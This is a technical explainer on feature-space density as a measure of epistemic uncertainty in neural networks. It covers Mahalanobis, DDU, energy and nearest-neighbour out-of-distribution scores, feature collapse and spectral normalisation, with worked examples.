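# Training-data density as a measure of epistemic uncertainty in neural networks, and what it assumes when used to detect out-of-distribution inputs

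## What is epistemic uncertainty, and why would density measure it?

Researchers use training-data density, among other measures, to estimate a neural network's epistemic uncertainty, which is the uncertainty in its predictions that comes from a lack of relevant data. The reasoning is that a prediction deserves less trust when few training examples resemble the input. The network computes a vector for each input, and inputs resemble each other when their vectors are close together. The density at a point in this vector space measures how tightly the training examples cluster around it. Researchers use density scores mainly to flag inputs unlike anything in the training set and to choose which unlabelled examples people should label next.

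Most of this work concerns classifiers. A classifier assigns an input x, such as an image, to one of a fixed set of classes, such as the ten digits. Most of its layers serve to turn x into a feature vector z = f(x), often a list of several hundred numbers. The last layer turns z into one score per class, and the softmax function converts the scores s into positive numbers that add up to one:

p(y = c | x) = exp(s_c) / Σ_k exp(s_k)

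Users read these numbers as probabilities. Their entropy, −Σ p log p, is zero when one class has probability 1 and largest when all classes are equally probable.

A softmax classifier's output probabilities must sum to one, so a digit classifier given a photograph of a shoe still divides all its probability among the ten digits, and nothing in its training determines how. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with five softmax networks trained on one-dimensional data with two labels. Where both labels occurred at the same inputs, all five networks gave high entropy. In a gap with no training data, some networks gave high entropy and others gave low entropy. Softmax entropy is therefore reliably high where labels are ambiguous, but not where training data is missing.

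### Noise and ignorance

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, use a coin and a word to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more data would not reduce it. The probability that a fair coin lands on heads is one half, and no amount of study improves on that prediction. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. A person who knows no Swahili might also give a probability of one half that "kichwa" means "head" rather than "tail", but could look it up in a dictionary. For a digit classifier, the uncertainty is aleatoric when half of all readers take a scrawl for a 4 and half for a 9, and epistemic when the input is a numeral from a script absent from the training set.

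Whether more knowledge could reduce an uncertainty depends on what is held fixed. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example in which two classes overlap when each data point has one measurement but separate when each has two, so uncertainty that looked irreducible disappears. For this reason, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split between reducible and irreducible uncertainty a modelling convention, not a property of the data. The usual convention fixes the form of the inputs and the type of model and lets only the number of training examples grow.

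### From unseen inputs to low density

A probability density gives probability per unit of volume. Integrating it over a region gives the probability that a random point falls in that region. Where the density is constant, this is the density multiplied by the region's volume. A density can exceed 1. For example, a number distributed uniformly between 0 and 0.5 has a density of 2 throughout that interval, since 2 × 0.5 = 1. In spaces of many dimensions, densities easily take extreme values. A uniform distribution over a ten-dimensional cube with sides of 0.5 has a density of 1,024. Researchers mostly work with the logarithm of the density. The density at z does not give the probability that z is a familiar input.

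Following Kendall and Gal, Mukhoti and colleagues use the working criterion that epistemic uncertainty should be high at an input x that is not in the training set, and should fall once x is added and the model is updated.

A simple count shows how feature density meets this criterion. If k of a trained network's N training examples have feature vectors inside a small ball of volume V around the features of a new input, then k/(N·V) estimates the density there. The uncertainty score is the negative logarithm of this density. Suppose N is 10,000 and k is 2, so the density is low and the score is high. Adding the input to the training set puts 3 examples out of 10,001 in the ball, which raises the density by nearly half and lowers the score. If the ball had held 200 examples to begin with, one more would have raised the density by only about half a percent. This fits the intuition that another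 example of something familiar teaches the network little.

The count holds all other features fixed, but retraining changes them. It also assumes that an unseen input lands away from the training examples in feature space. A network can map a strange input onto familiar features, so Mukhoti and colleagues accept density as a proxy only under assumptions about that space. The criterion specifies a direction but not an amount, so quantities other than density also satisfy it, such as the distance to the nearest training example.

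As a check, Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on growing portions of two datasets and measured the average log density of the test images. On Dirty-MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, many of them ambiguous, the average rose from about −273 trillion with 1% of the training data to −79 trillion with 2% and −1,279 with 10%. On CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, it rose from −1,715 with 10% of the data to −1,290 with 20% and −325 with all of it. Softmax entropy showed no steady trend. For the same increasing portions of data, it was 0.74, 0.66 and 0.83 on the digits, and 0.32, 0.23 and 0.27 on the photographs.

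The change is in the right direction on both datasets, but the test is less strict than the criterion because the training set gained images similar to the test images, not the test images themselves. A new network with its own feature space was also trained on each portion, so some of the rise may come from differences in scale between those spaces. The values in the trillions probably arise because the density model had too few examples to estimate its spread, and reading them as degrees of ignorance would be a mistake.

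A more general reason to expect density to track ignorance is that neural networks are flexible. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that a very flexible model makes no explicit assumption about the overall shape of the relation between inputs and labels, so it learns region by region. In a region without examples, many different class boundaries fit the training data equally well. They call this ignorance, and distinguish it from conflict, which arises where classes overlap. A rigid model can be well determined even where there is no data, as a straight line is in the middle of a range with well-measured points at both ends. The case for density is therefore strongest for models that make the fewest assumptions.

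### Rival definitions under one name

Epistemic uncertainty has no single agreed formula. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) found that researchers use density-based, information-based and variance-based quantities for what is supposedly the same concept.

The density-based definition equates epistemic uncertainty with the surprise of meeting a feature vector, −log q(z), where q is the estimated density of the training features; this is the version of Postels, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations*. The information-based definition takes the mutual information between the label Y and the model's parameters ω, given the input x and the training data D:

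I[Y; ω | x, D] = H[Y | x, D] − E_ω[ H[Y | x, ω] ]

Here H is entropy, and E_ω averages over the parameter settings that remain plausible after training. *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) sets out the variance-based definition for numerical predictions. This definition measures epistemic uncertainty as the variance of the average prediction across those same settings, Var_ω( E[Y | x, ω] ).

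Suppose, for example, that two equally plausible parameter settings remain, and that for some input one gives class 1 a probability of one while the other gives it zero. The averaged prediction is one half, with an entropy of log 2, or about 0.69, while each setting alone has an entropy of zero. The mutual information is therefore 0.69 and the variance is 0.25, both the maximum for two classes. If both settings had given one half, as for a coin known to be fair, both measures would be zero. Neither calculation uses the density. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* works through the same case and concludes that the density-based answer is neither a maximum nor a minimum. That answer depends on how much training data lies near the input compared with elsewhere, and on assumptions about the whole input space. The article also describes a school of thought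 that measures uncertainty by how many models remain plausible. On that view, the uncertainty here is close to zero, because training has already excluded all but two.

Postels and colleagues explain why they measure density in feature space rather than on the raw input. A density over raw images would be the same for every network. It would also respond to details irrelevant to the task, and it is hard to estimate in so many dimensions. Features depend on the network, so a density over them might reflect what that network can and cannot do.

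Bickford Smith and colleagues do not think that any of the popular formulas deserves the name outright. What researchers often want, they argue, is the amount by which predictive uncertainty would fall if the model received unlimited further data. Mutual information only estimates that amount, and in simulations simple enough to allow exact calculation they found that the estimate can be far off while data are few. They propose to start from a decision and the loss attached to it. Uncertainty is then the loss that one expects from the best available action, and its reducible part is the expected fall in that loss as new data arrive from a stated source. On this scheme −log q(z) has no direct place, since neither a loss nor a prediction appears in it; it would have to earn its use by correlating with something that does. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026)

 

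agrees that the two-way split is overloaded. Where Bickford Smith and colleagues keep a model's uncertainty apart from its measured performance, *Subjective Risk Decomposition* builds the comparison with reality into the risk itself, as a bias term.

Jiménez and colleagues add that epistemic uncertainty has several sources: a model class that cannot represent the true relationship, systematic error from regularisation and limited data, chance in which examples entered the training set, randomness in the training procedure, and a shift between training and test data. Low feature density is most directly a sign of this shift, and it does little to reveal systematic error in regions with many training examples.

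### Out-of-distribution inputs and AUROC

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not come from the distribution that produced the training data. For a network trained on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing are OOD, but new handwritten digits from the same source are not. Because the definition depends on where an input came from rather than what it looks like, an OOD input can occasionally closely resemble a training example.

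Researchers often test measures of epistemic uncertainty by how well they detect OOD inputs. Postels and colleagues argue that these are different tasks. Whether an input is OOD does not depend on the model, while epistemic uncertainty should reflect how well a given model generalises, and a model can generalise well to some OOD inputs.

Researchers usually measure a detector's performance by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs that the detector catches against the share of familiar inputs that it flags by mistake, as the threshold for flagging an input varies. The area under it equals the chance that a random OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one. Suppose three familiar inputs score 1, 2 and 4, and two OOD inputs score 3 and 5. The OOD input scores higher in five of the six possible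 OOD-familiar pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

In one test, Mukhoti and colleagues used a network trained on Dirty-MNIST to distinguish digits from clothing. The network's softmax entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83, and its feature density reached 0.999. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every density or taking logarithms leaves it unchanged. A high AUROC is therefore no evidence that the size of a score is meaningful, and it does not provide the threshold that a working detector needs.

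### Two overloaded words

"Normalisation" has three meanings in this literature. Normalising a density means scaling it so that it integrates to one over its space. Spectral normalisation rescales the weights of a network's layer to limit how much that layer can stretch distances. Normalising features means rescaling the feature vectors, for example to unit length, or so that each coordinate has the same spread across the training set. None of these implies another. For example, a score computed from the features of a spectrally normalised network may have no finite integral, and a normalised density can be fitted to features that haven't been rescaled.

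"Prior" is just as ambiguous. In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a distribution that expresses what one assumes before seeing the data, but it can be a distribution over different things. A prior over class probabilities describes which class probabilities are plausible for an input before there is any evidence about it. A prior over functions describes which input-to-output relations are plausible. A Gaussian process, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman explain, specifies such a prior through a mean function and a kernel, which sets how strongly the outputs at two inputs vary together. A prior over inputs describes which inputs are likely to arrive, and may cover inputs from outside the training distribution. A digit classifier can have a carefully chosen prior over functions without assuming anything about how often it will be given an image of a shoe.

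## How does feature density become an uncertainty score?

Counting the training examples in a small ball around a new input rarely works in several hundred dimensions, because almost every such ball is empty. Most methods therefore assume a shape for the density and estimate only its parameters. The most common choice is one Gaussian per class, each defined by its centre and spread.

### The Mahalanobis score

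Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, took ready-trained classifiers and left their weights alone. For each class c they averaged the feature vectors f(x) of the N_c training examples with that label, which gives the class mean μ_c. They then computed a single covariance matrix Σ from all N examples. It describes how far, and in which directions, examples scatter around the mean of their own class:

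μ_c = (1/N_c) Σ_{i: y_i = c} f(x_i)

Σ = (1/N) Σ_c Σ_{i: y_i = c} (f(x_i) − μ_c)(f(x_i) − μ_c)ᵀ

The score of a new input depends on the nearest class:

M(x) = max_c [ −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c) ]

Without its minus sign, the quantity in brackets is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to the spread of the data. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25. A point two units from the mean along the first axis has a squared distance of 2²/4 = 1. A point two units from the mean along the second axis has a squared distance of 2²/0.25 = 16, because training examples are rarely that far from the mean in that direction. The Euclidean distance is 2 in both cases.

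The logarithm of a Gaussian density is minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance, plus a constant that depends only on the covariance. All classes share Σ, so the constant is the same for every class, and ranking inputs by M(x) is the same as ranking them by their log density under the nearest class.

The reason for choosing Gaussians with a shared covariance comes from the softmax. If the features of each class follow such a Gaussian, Bayes' rule makes the probability of class c proportional to the class's share of the data, π_c, times the exponential of

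−½ zᵀΣ⁻¹z + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹z − ½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. The remaining terms are linear in z, so the class probabilities are those of a softmax layer with weights Σ⁻¹μ_c and bias −½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c + log π_c. The Gaussian model is called Gaussian discriminant analysis (GDA). Lee and colleagues infer that the features of a trained softmax classifier might follow such Gaussians.

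The features in each class might follow Gaussians with a shared covariance, but the derivation does not show this, because many other densities also give a softmax. The term −½ zᵀΣ⁻¹z makes the Gaussian density fall off far from the data, but it cancels in the softmax, so a classifier can be perfect even if the features' density does not fall off that way. To support the Gaussian assumption, Lee and colleagues assigned test images to the class with the nearest mean and got about the same accuracy as the softmax. This is good evidence that the Gaussians put the class boundaries in the right place, but weak evidence about density in regions where no test image fell.

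Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, call the assumption of a shared covariance implausible and attribute the score's success to information in the features that is not useful for classification. This fits with how much the original method gained from two additions. One shifts each input slightly in the direction that raises its score before computing the final score. The other takes a weighted sum of scores from several layers, with weights learned on validation examples. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers as the OOD inputs, the two additions together raised the AUROC from 0.939 to 0.991.

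*Igeood* (2022) reports that the covariance matrix Σ often lacks full rank, meaning the training features do not vary in some directions. Σ then has no inverse, so implementations use a pseudo-inverse, which gives those directions zero weight. An input that differs from the training data only in those directions therefore gets the same score as one that does not differ at all, even though no training example varies that way.

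### Deep Deterministic Uncertainty

Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), the method of Mukhoti and colleagues, keeps the Gaussians and drops both additions. Instead it constrains the network during training, with spectral normalisation and connections that let each layer's input bypass the layer, to discourage unfamiliar inputs from landing on familiar features. The procedure is short:

1. Train the constrained classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss, −log p(y | x), where y is the correct label.
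2. Pass the training set through the network once and collect the feature vectors z.
3. For each class y, compute the mean μ_y and covariance Σ_y of its feature vectors, and its share π_y of the training examples.
4. For a new input, compute z and its density q(z) = Σ_y q(z | y) q(y), where q(z | y) is the Gaussian with mean μ_y and covariance Σ_y, and q(y) = π_y.
5. If q(z) is below a threshold, treat the input as OOD and disregard the softmax. Otherwise, read the softmax entropy as aleatoric uncertainty.

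The labels identify which Gaussian produced each training point, so the mixture can be fitted in one pass instead of by the usual iterative procedure. Neither the fit nor the threshold needs OOD examples. Mukhoti and colleagues set the threshold so that about 99% of training examples have a higher density. Copying their published pseudo-code would reverse the test, because it stores the log density as "epistemic uncertainty" and flags inputs above the threshold, whereas the method calls for flagging those below it.

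Unlike the Mahalanobis score, DDU gives each class its own covariance, which Mukhoti and colleagues found to improve OOD detection. The constant in the log density then varies between classes. For example, suppose two one-dimensional classes have standard deviations of 0.1 and 10, and each has a point one standard deviation from its mean. Both points have a squared Mahalanobis distance of 1, so each is equally typical of its class. But the density is 2.42 in the compact class and 0.0242 in the diffuse one, so DDU scores the second point as far less familiar. This is right if density stands for the number of examples nearby, since the diffuse class has fewer examples per unit of volume.

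Estimating a separate covariance matrix for each class also takes more data. With 512 features, a common size, each matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, and a matrix estimated from n examples has nonzero variance in at most n − 1 directions. This probably explains why the smallest subsets of Dirty-MNIST gave average log densities tens to hundreds of trillions below zero. One per cent of the dataset is 1,200 images, or about 120 per class, and two per cent gives about 240 per class. The extreme values disappeared at ten per cent, which gives about 1,200 images per class, more than the number of features.

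In their survey, Gillis and Trappenberg group DDU with methods that produce a closed-form result from a single pass through one network. These methods need little compute, but each offers only its own built-in measure of uncertainty. DDU can't provide mutual information, for instance, because that requires comparing several plausible models and DDU has only one.

### A two-class example

Suppose that the feature space has two dimensions and that two equally common classes have means (0,0) and (4,0). Each has the identity matrix as its covariance, so its examples scatter equally in all directions with a variance of 1. The density at z is then

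q(z) = ½ · (1/2π) · [ exp(−d₁²/2) + exp(−d₂²/2) ]

where d₁ and d₂ are the distances from z to the two means. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of the second class are 4x − 8, where x is the first coordinate of z. The second coordinate has no influence on the class probabilities.

| Point | Probability of second class | Entropy | Density q(z) | −log q(z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4,0) | 0.9997 | 0.003 | 0.0796 | 2.5 |
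| (2,0) | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.0215 | 3.8 |
| (8,0) | nearly 1 | nearly 0 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 10.5 |
| (2,6) | 0.5 | 0.693 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 21.8 |

The class probabilities are split evenly at both (2,0) and (2,6), so no score computed from them alone can distinguish the two points. The point (2,0) lies where the edges of the two clouds overlap, among many training examples of both classes, and its even split reflects that mix. The density at (2,6) is about 65 million times lower, and the even split there comes from extending the class boundary into a region with no training examples.

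The classifier is more certain at (8,0) than at (4,0), the centre of the second class, because the log-odds keep growing with x. Its odds at (8,0) are about 26 billion to one, yet the density is about 3,000 times lower than at (4,0). About 99% of training examples in this example have a density above 0.0008. With that threshold, DDU would flag both (8,0) and (2,6) and report (2,0) as in-distribution but ambiguous.

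Summing over classes, as DDU does, also gives a different result from taking the nearest class. The points (2,0) and (−2,0) are both two units from the nearest mean, so they have the same Mahalanobis score, but the density at (2,0) is twice as high because both classes contribute to it.

### Dirty-MNIST

Ordinary benchmark datasets contain few ambiguous images, so the difference between the two kinds of uncertainty is hard to see on them. Mukhoti and colleagues built Dirty-MNIST to show it. The training set has 60,000 ordinary handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and 60,000 ambiguous ones. To make each ambiguous digit, they used a neural network to compress two digits into short vectors, mixed the vectors, and decoded the mixture into an image. They then gave each ambiguous image several labels, drawn at random according to the probabilities predicted by an ensemble of digit classifiers,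 so a shape between 4 and 9 can appear under both labels.

Mukhoti and colleagues trained three image classifiers on this dataset and used pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST as the OOD inputs. Two of the classifiers, LeNet and VGG-16, are older designs without bypass connections. The third, ResNet-18, has bypass connections and was trained with spectral normalisation.

| Network | AUROC of softmax entropy | AUROC of feature density |
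|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.842 | 0.714 |
| VGG-16 | 0.840 | 0.890 |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation | 0.830 | 0.999 |

Softmax entropy performed about equally in all three. It was low for clear digits and high for ambiguous ones, as it should be, but for clothing it took almost any value. A threshold on entropy therefore flags some of the clothing but also wrongly flags ambiguous digits, and it passes the rest of the clothing as clear digits. Lowering the threshold to catch more clothing also flags more digits.

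Feature density separated clothing from digits almost perfectly in the ResNet. In LeNet it did worse than entropy, because many clothing images had features close to those of digits. The Gaussian method was the same each time, so the difference comes from the features. However, the three networks also differ in size and design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of spectral normalisation.

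Density could not separate clear digits from ambiguous ones, and their densities overlapped even in the ResNet. A measure of epistemic uncertainty should behave this way, because the network has seen many ambiguous digits, which make up half of the training set. DDU needs the softmax entropy to tell them from clear ones.

The dataset makes the division look tidier than it may be elsewhere. While building it, Mukhoti and colleagues removed junk by discarding generated images on which their ensemble's classifiers disagreed too much. This also removed images that are both ambiguous and unfamiliar, such as a badly smudged numeral in an unusual style. DDU gives only a low density for such images. Mukhoti and colleagues regard aleatoric uncertainty as meaningful only for inputs that the training distribution could have produced.

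### Why one mixture cannot do both jobs

DDU's mixture contains class probabilities of its own, because Bayes' rule turns q(z | y) and q(y) into q(y | z). It would be simpler to use these and discard the softmax layer. Mukhoti and colleagues advise against it because of what they call an objective mismatch. For any mixture,

log q(y, z) = log q(z) + log q(y | z)

The best density model maximises the average of log q(z) over the data, and the best class probabilities maximise the average of log q(y | z). Fitting one Gaussian per class, as GDA does, maximises the sum of these two averages. Both terms depend on the same means and covariances, so a mixture with one component per class may be unable to maximise both at once (their Proposition 5.3). If a mixture does maximise both, it must be the GDA fit, but the GDA fit is not guaranteed to maximise either.

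The conflict appears when some of the data are mislabelled. Mukhoti and colleagues fitted mixtures to three artificial classes with 4% label noise and found that each of the three objectives had a different optimum. The GDA fit assigned almost no aleatoric uncertainty to a point that the noise had made ambiguous.

Suppose that 4% of the labels in each class of the two-class example are switched at random. The feature vectors do not change, so the original Gaussians, centred on (0,0) and (4,0), still describe the density exactly. But they give the second class a probability of 0.03% at (0,0), where 4% of the points are now labelled as that class. Fitting GDA to the noisy labels moves the means inward to (0.16, 0) and (3.84, 0) and raises the variance along the x-axis from 1 to 1.61. The probability at (0,0) rises to 1%, still only a quarter of the correct value, and the density at the midpoint,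 (2,0), rises to 0.044, about twice the true value.

DDU avoids half of this problem by taking class probabilities from the softmax layer, which is trained for that purpose with the cross-entropy loss. The density still comes from the GDA fit, so it may not be the best available. Mukhoti and colleagues acknowledge that more flexible density models might do better, but they prefer GDA because it is simple and already performs well.

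### The energy score

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, derive a score from the classifier's outputs alone, without fitting any density model. Let f_c(x) be the logit of class c, that is, the number that the last layer passes to the softmax. The energy of an input is

E(x) = −T log Σ_c exp(f_c(x)/T)

where T is a temperature. Larger values of T made the score less discriminating in their tests, and they recommend T = 1. Higher energy is supposed to mean a less familiar input.

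At T = 1, the energy is minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator (*Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2025). Dividing by that denominator removes the overall size of the logits from the class probabilities, but the energy keeps it (*Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, 2026). Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as 12, 11 and 10, but the negative energy is 2.4 for the first set and 12.4 for the second. In an example from Liu and colleagues, one network gave a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number almost equal confidence, 1.0 and 0.99, but their negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

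The interpretation as a density comes from energy-based models, which define p(x) = exp(−E(x))/Z, where Z is the total of exp(−E(x)) over all possible inputs and makes the density integrate to one. The log-sum-exp is −E(x), which equals log p(x) + log Z, so it is an unnormalised log density. Z is practically impossible to compute for images, but *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) notes that log Z is the same for every input, so leaving it out does not change the ranking.

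That argument holds only if exp(−E(x)) is proportional to the density of the training data. Liu and colleagues argue that it tends to be, because cross-entropy training pushes energy down on training inputs. Their gradient formula does not fully support this. For a training example with label y, the loss pushes the correct logit up with strength 1 − p(y | x) and every other logit j down with strength p(j | x). The probabilities add up to one, so the upward and downward pushes cancel exactly. Adding the same amount to all logits of an input leaves the loss unchanged but lowers the energy by that amount. The loss therefore does not determine the energy, even if training usually lowers it in practice.

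In the two-class example, logits of 4 − 2x and 2x − 4 reproduce all the class probabilities. Their log-sum-exp is 4.0 at both class means and 0.69 at (2,0), which seems reasonable. But it is also 0.69 at (2,6), where there is almost no density, and 12 at (8,0), so that remote point would score as more familiar than either class mean. Adding −½‖z − (2,0)‖² − 2 − log 4π to both logits would make log-sum-exp exactly equal to log q(z) without changing any class probability. A linear last layer cannot produce this quadratic term, and cross-entropy does not reward it because it leaves the class probabilities unchanged.

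The energy score works better in real networks than in this example, partly because unfamiliar images often produce shorter feature vectors, and so smaller logits. The score then reflects the strength of the features that the classifier uses, which can help identify unfamiliar inputs even though it is not a density.

Liu and colleagues also offer a version that trains on a large collection of outlier images. It penalises energies above a margin m_in on familiar images and below a higher margin m_out on outliers. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) works out what a perfectly trained network would then compute. The optimal energy is a weighted average,

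E(x) = p(in | x) · m_in + (1 − p(in | x)) · m_out

where p(in | x) is the probability that x came from the familiar images and not from the outliers. After this training the energy measures how well a particular collection of outliers explains the input compared with the training data. A different collection would give a different score for the same density.

### Distance to the nearest neighbours

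Another way to avoid Gaussians is to compare new inputs directly with the training examples. Sun, Ming and colleagues do this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022). They scale every feature vector to length one and store the training set's vectors. For a new input, they measure r_k, the distance to its k-th nearest stored vector, and flag the input as out-of-distribution if r_k exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold so that, for example, 95% of familiar inputs pass. For CIFAR-10 they used k = 50.

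This is a density estimate because it reverses the ball count. Instead of fixing a ball and counting the examples inside, it fixes the count at k and measures how large the ball must be. If a ball of radius r_k contains k of n examples and its volume is c · r_k^m in m dimensions, the estimated density is

k / (n · c · r_k^m)

A small distance thus means a high density, and the two rank inputs the same way, but density changes much faster than distance. Unit vectors with 512 coordinates lie on a 511-dimensional surface, so a 10% larger distance lowers the estimated density by a factor of 1.1⁵¹¹, or about 10²¹. Sun and colleagues detected OOD inputs almost as well after storing only a random 1% of the training set and reducing k from 1,000 to 10. The formula explains why, since the two changes together leave the ratio k/n the same.

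They argue against Gaussians partly because a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that each class's features follow a normal distribution. With thousands of examples, such a test can reject normality because of even small departures from it, so the result does not show how badly a Gaussian fit would misjudge the density. Their alternative is also not as free of assumptions as they claim. To prove that their rule matches the best possible decision, they assume that OOD features are equally likely to fall anywhere outside the region where training features are dense.

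In one of their experiments, the choice of features mattered more than the choice of estimator. The detector used a network trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images. It mistook 38% of OOD images for familiar ones when the feature vectors were scaled to length one, and about 99% when they were not. Familiar images had longer feature vectors, so they were further apart from one another than the short vectors of unfamiliar images were from other vectors. Scaling fixes this by discarding length, but it also discards whatever length reveals about unfamiliarity. In the two-class example, (4,0) and (8,0) both become (1,0), so the centre of a class and a point far outside it get the same density.

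## What keeps unfamiliar inputs apart from the training data in feature space?

The Mahalanobis score, the Gaussian density and the nearest-neighbour distance are all computed from the feature vector z = f(x). If f maps two inputs to the same vector, they get the same score, however different they are. In *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) gave the name "feature collapse" to the case where f maps an unfamiliar input to the same features as training inputs.

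Collapse happens because classification training rewards only features that help to separate the classes. Van Amersfoort and colleagues give an example with two measurements, x₁ and x₂, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The label is the sign of x₁, except that noise occasionally flips it. The best possible classifier ignores x₂, so a network may reduce its input to the single feature z = x₁. The input (1, 1000) then has z = 1, which is common in the training data, even though no training example has an x₂ anywhere near 1000. A better density estimator would not detect the anomaly, because z leaves out x₂.

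### The bi-Lipschitz condition

To rule out collapse, one can require the feature map to preserve distances roughly. A map f is bi-Lipschitz if there are positive constants A and B such that, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

A · d(x, x′) ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ B · d(x, x′)

Here d is a chosen distance between inputs. The lower bound prevents collapse, because an input at distance D or more from every training input stays at least A·D from every training feature. The upper bound prevents oversensitivity. Without it, a little noise could move a familiar image's features far from the training features and cause a false alarm, and similar images might not get similar predictions.

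Neither bound can replace the other. A map that sends every input to the same vector satisfies any upper bound, while a map can satisfy a lower bound and still scatter near-identical images across feature space.

The ratio B/A matters more than either constant alone, since multiplying all features by ten changes both constants but leaves relative distances the same. Suppose that training inputs typically lie at distance r from their nearest neighbours. Their features may then be up to B·r apart, while an unfamiliar input at distance D from the training data is guaranteed only to be at least A·D from the training features. The condition therefore guarantees that the unfamiliar input is more isolated in feature space than a typical training example only if D/r exceeds B/A.

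### What residual blocks guarantee

Residual networks (ResNets) consist mostly of blocks that compute x + g(x). A bypass carries the input x forward unchanged, and the branch g adds a correction. Suppose that g stretches distances by a factor of at most c. The triangle inequality then gives an upper bound for one block,

‖x + g(x) − x′ − g(x′)‖ ≤ ‖x − x′‖ + ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + c) ‖x − x′‖

and a lower one,

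‖x + g(x) − x′ − g(x′)‖ ≥ ‖x − x′‖ − ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≥ (1 − c) ‖x − x′‖

The branch can cancel at most a fraction c of the difference that the bypass carries forward, so if c is below 1, some of the difference always remains. Each block multiplies the lower bound by 1 − c and the upper bound by 1 + c, so after L blocks the bounds are A = (1 − c)^L and B = (1 + c)^L.

These bounds weaken quickly. With c = 0.5 and ten blocks, A is about 0.001 and B about 58, so B/A is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. An unfamiliar input would have to be that many times as far from the training data as training inputs are from their neighbours before the theorem guaranteed anything useful. With c = 0.1 the ratio is only 7.4, but each block can then change its input very little. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, warn that too strict a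 limit pushes the network towards the identity map and makes it generalise worse.

A simple network can reach both extremes. The branch g(x₁, x₂) = (0.5x₁, −0.5x₂) satisfies the limit c = 0.5, and ten blocks with this branch stretch x₁ by a factor of about 58 and shrink x₂ by a factor of 1,024. They map the input (1, 1000) to (57.7, 0.98), so the large anomaly in x₂ becomes smaller in Euclidean distance than the ordinary spread of x₁.

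A Gaussian with a fitted covariance would still detect the input, because the training examples' spread in x₂ has shrunk by the same factor, leaving the input a thousand standard deviations out. How useful a weak lower bound is therefore depends on the score applied to the features. A score that adapts to the features' spread in each direction can correct for uneven stretching, but no score can recover differences between inputs that a complete collapse has removed.

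### Fewer features than pixels

The derivation requires x and g(x) to have the same number of dimensions, since the block adds them. Image classifiers reduce that number. A CIFAR-10 photograph contains 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and a typical feature vector has 512. Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021) proved in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* that no map from n dimensions into fewer than n is bi-Lipschitz, so the lower bound cannot hold for all inputs to these classifiers.

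The case of two input dimensions and one feature shows why. A continuous map from the plane to a line assigns a number to each point on a circle. The difference between the numbers at a point and at its opposite changes sign as the point moves halfway round the circle, so it must be zero somewhere. The two opposite points there have the same feature. Because the circle can be any size, the lower bound fails even for inputs that are arbitrarily far apart. The Borsuk–Ulam theorem extends this argument to any number of dimensions.

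Smith and colleagues also explain how to find such pairs. With n input values and m features, at least n − m independent directions around any image leave the features unchanged to first order. A step of length ε in one of these directions moves the features by only about ε². Covering a distance C takes C/ε steps, so the features move by about C·ε in total, and shorter steps can make this as small as desired. Based on this, they built an algorithm that takes random steps and removes from each the part that would change the distance in feature space. They used it to find pairs of clearly different images that a standard network maps to almost the same features.

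The theorem covers all possible inputs, but real photographs may fill only a thin part of that space. Liu, Padhy and colleagues concede that preserving distances strictly is impossible and probably undesirable, and they aim to preserve them approximately instead. They point out that a map can nearly preserve distances even when it removes many dimensions. This is true for a limited set of points, such as a collection of photographs, but the unfamiliar inputs a detector must handle may not belong to any such set.

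### Spectral normalisation

To enforce a limit c, training has to control how much each layer stretches distances. A layer that computes a(Wx + b), where a is the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero, stretches distances by at most the spectral norm of W. This norm is the largest singular value of W, the greatest factor by which W lengthens any vector. The bound holds because b cancels when two values of Wx + b are subtracted, and the ReLU never increases distances.

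Computing this norm exactly at every training step would be slow, so spectral normalisation estimates it by power iteration:

1. Start from a vector u, compute Wᵀu and scale it to length one. Call the result v.
2. Compute Wv, scale it to length one, and use it as the new u.
3. Estimate the norm as λ = uᵀWv.
4. If λ exceeds c, replace W with cW/λ. Otherwise leave W alone.

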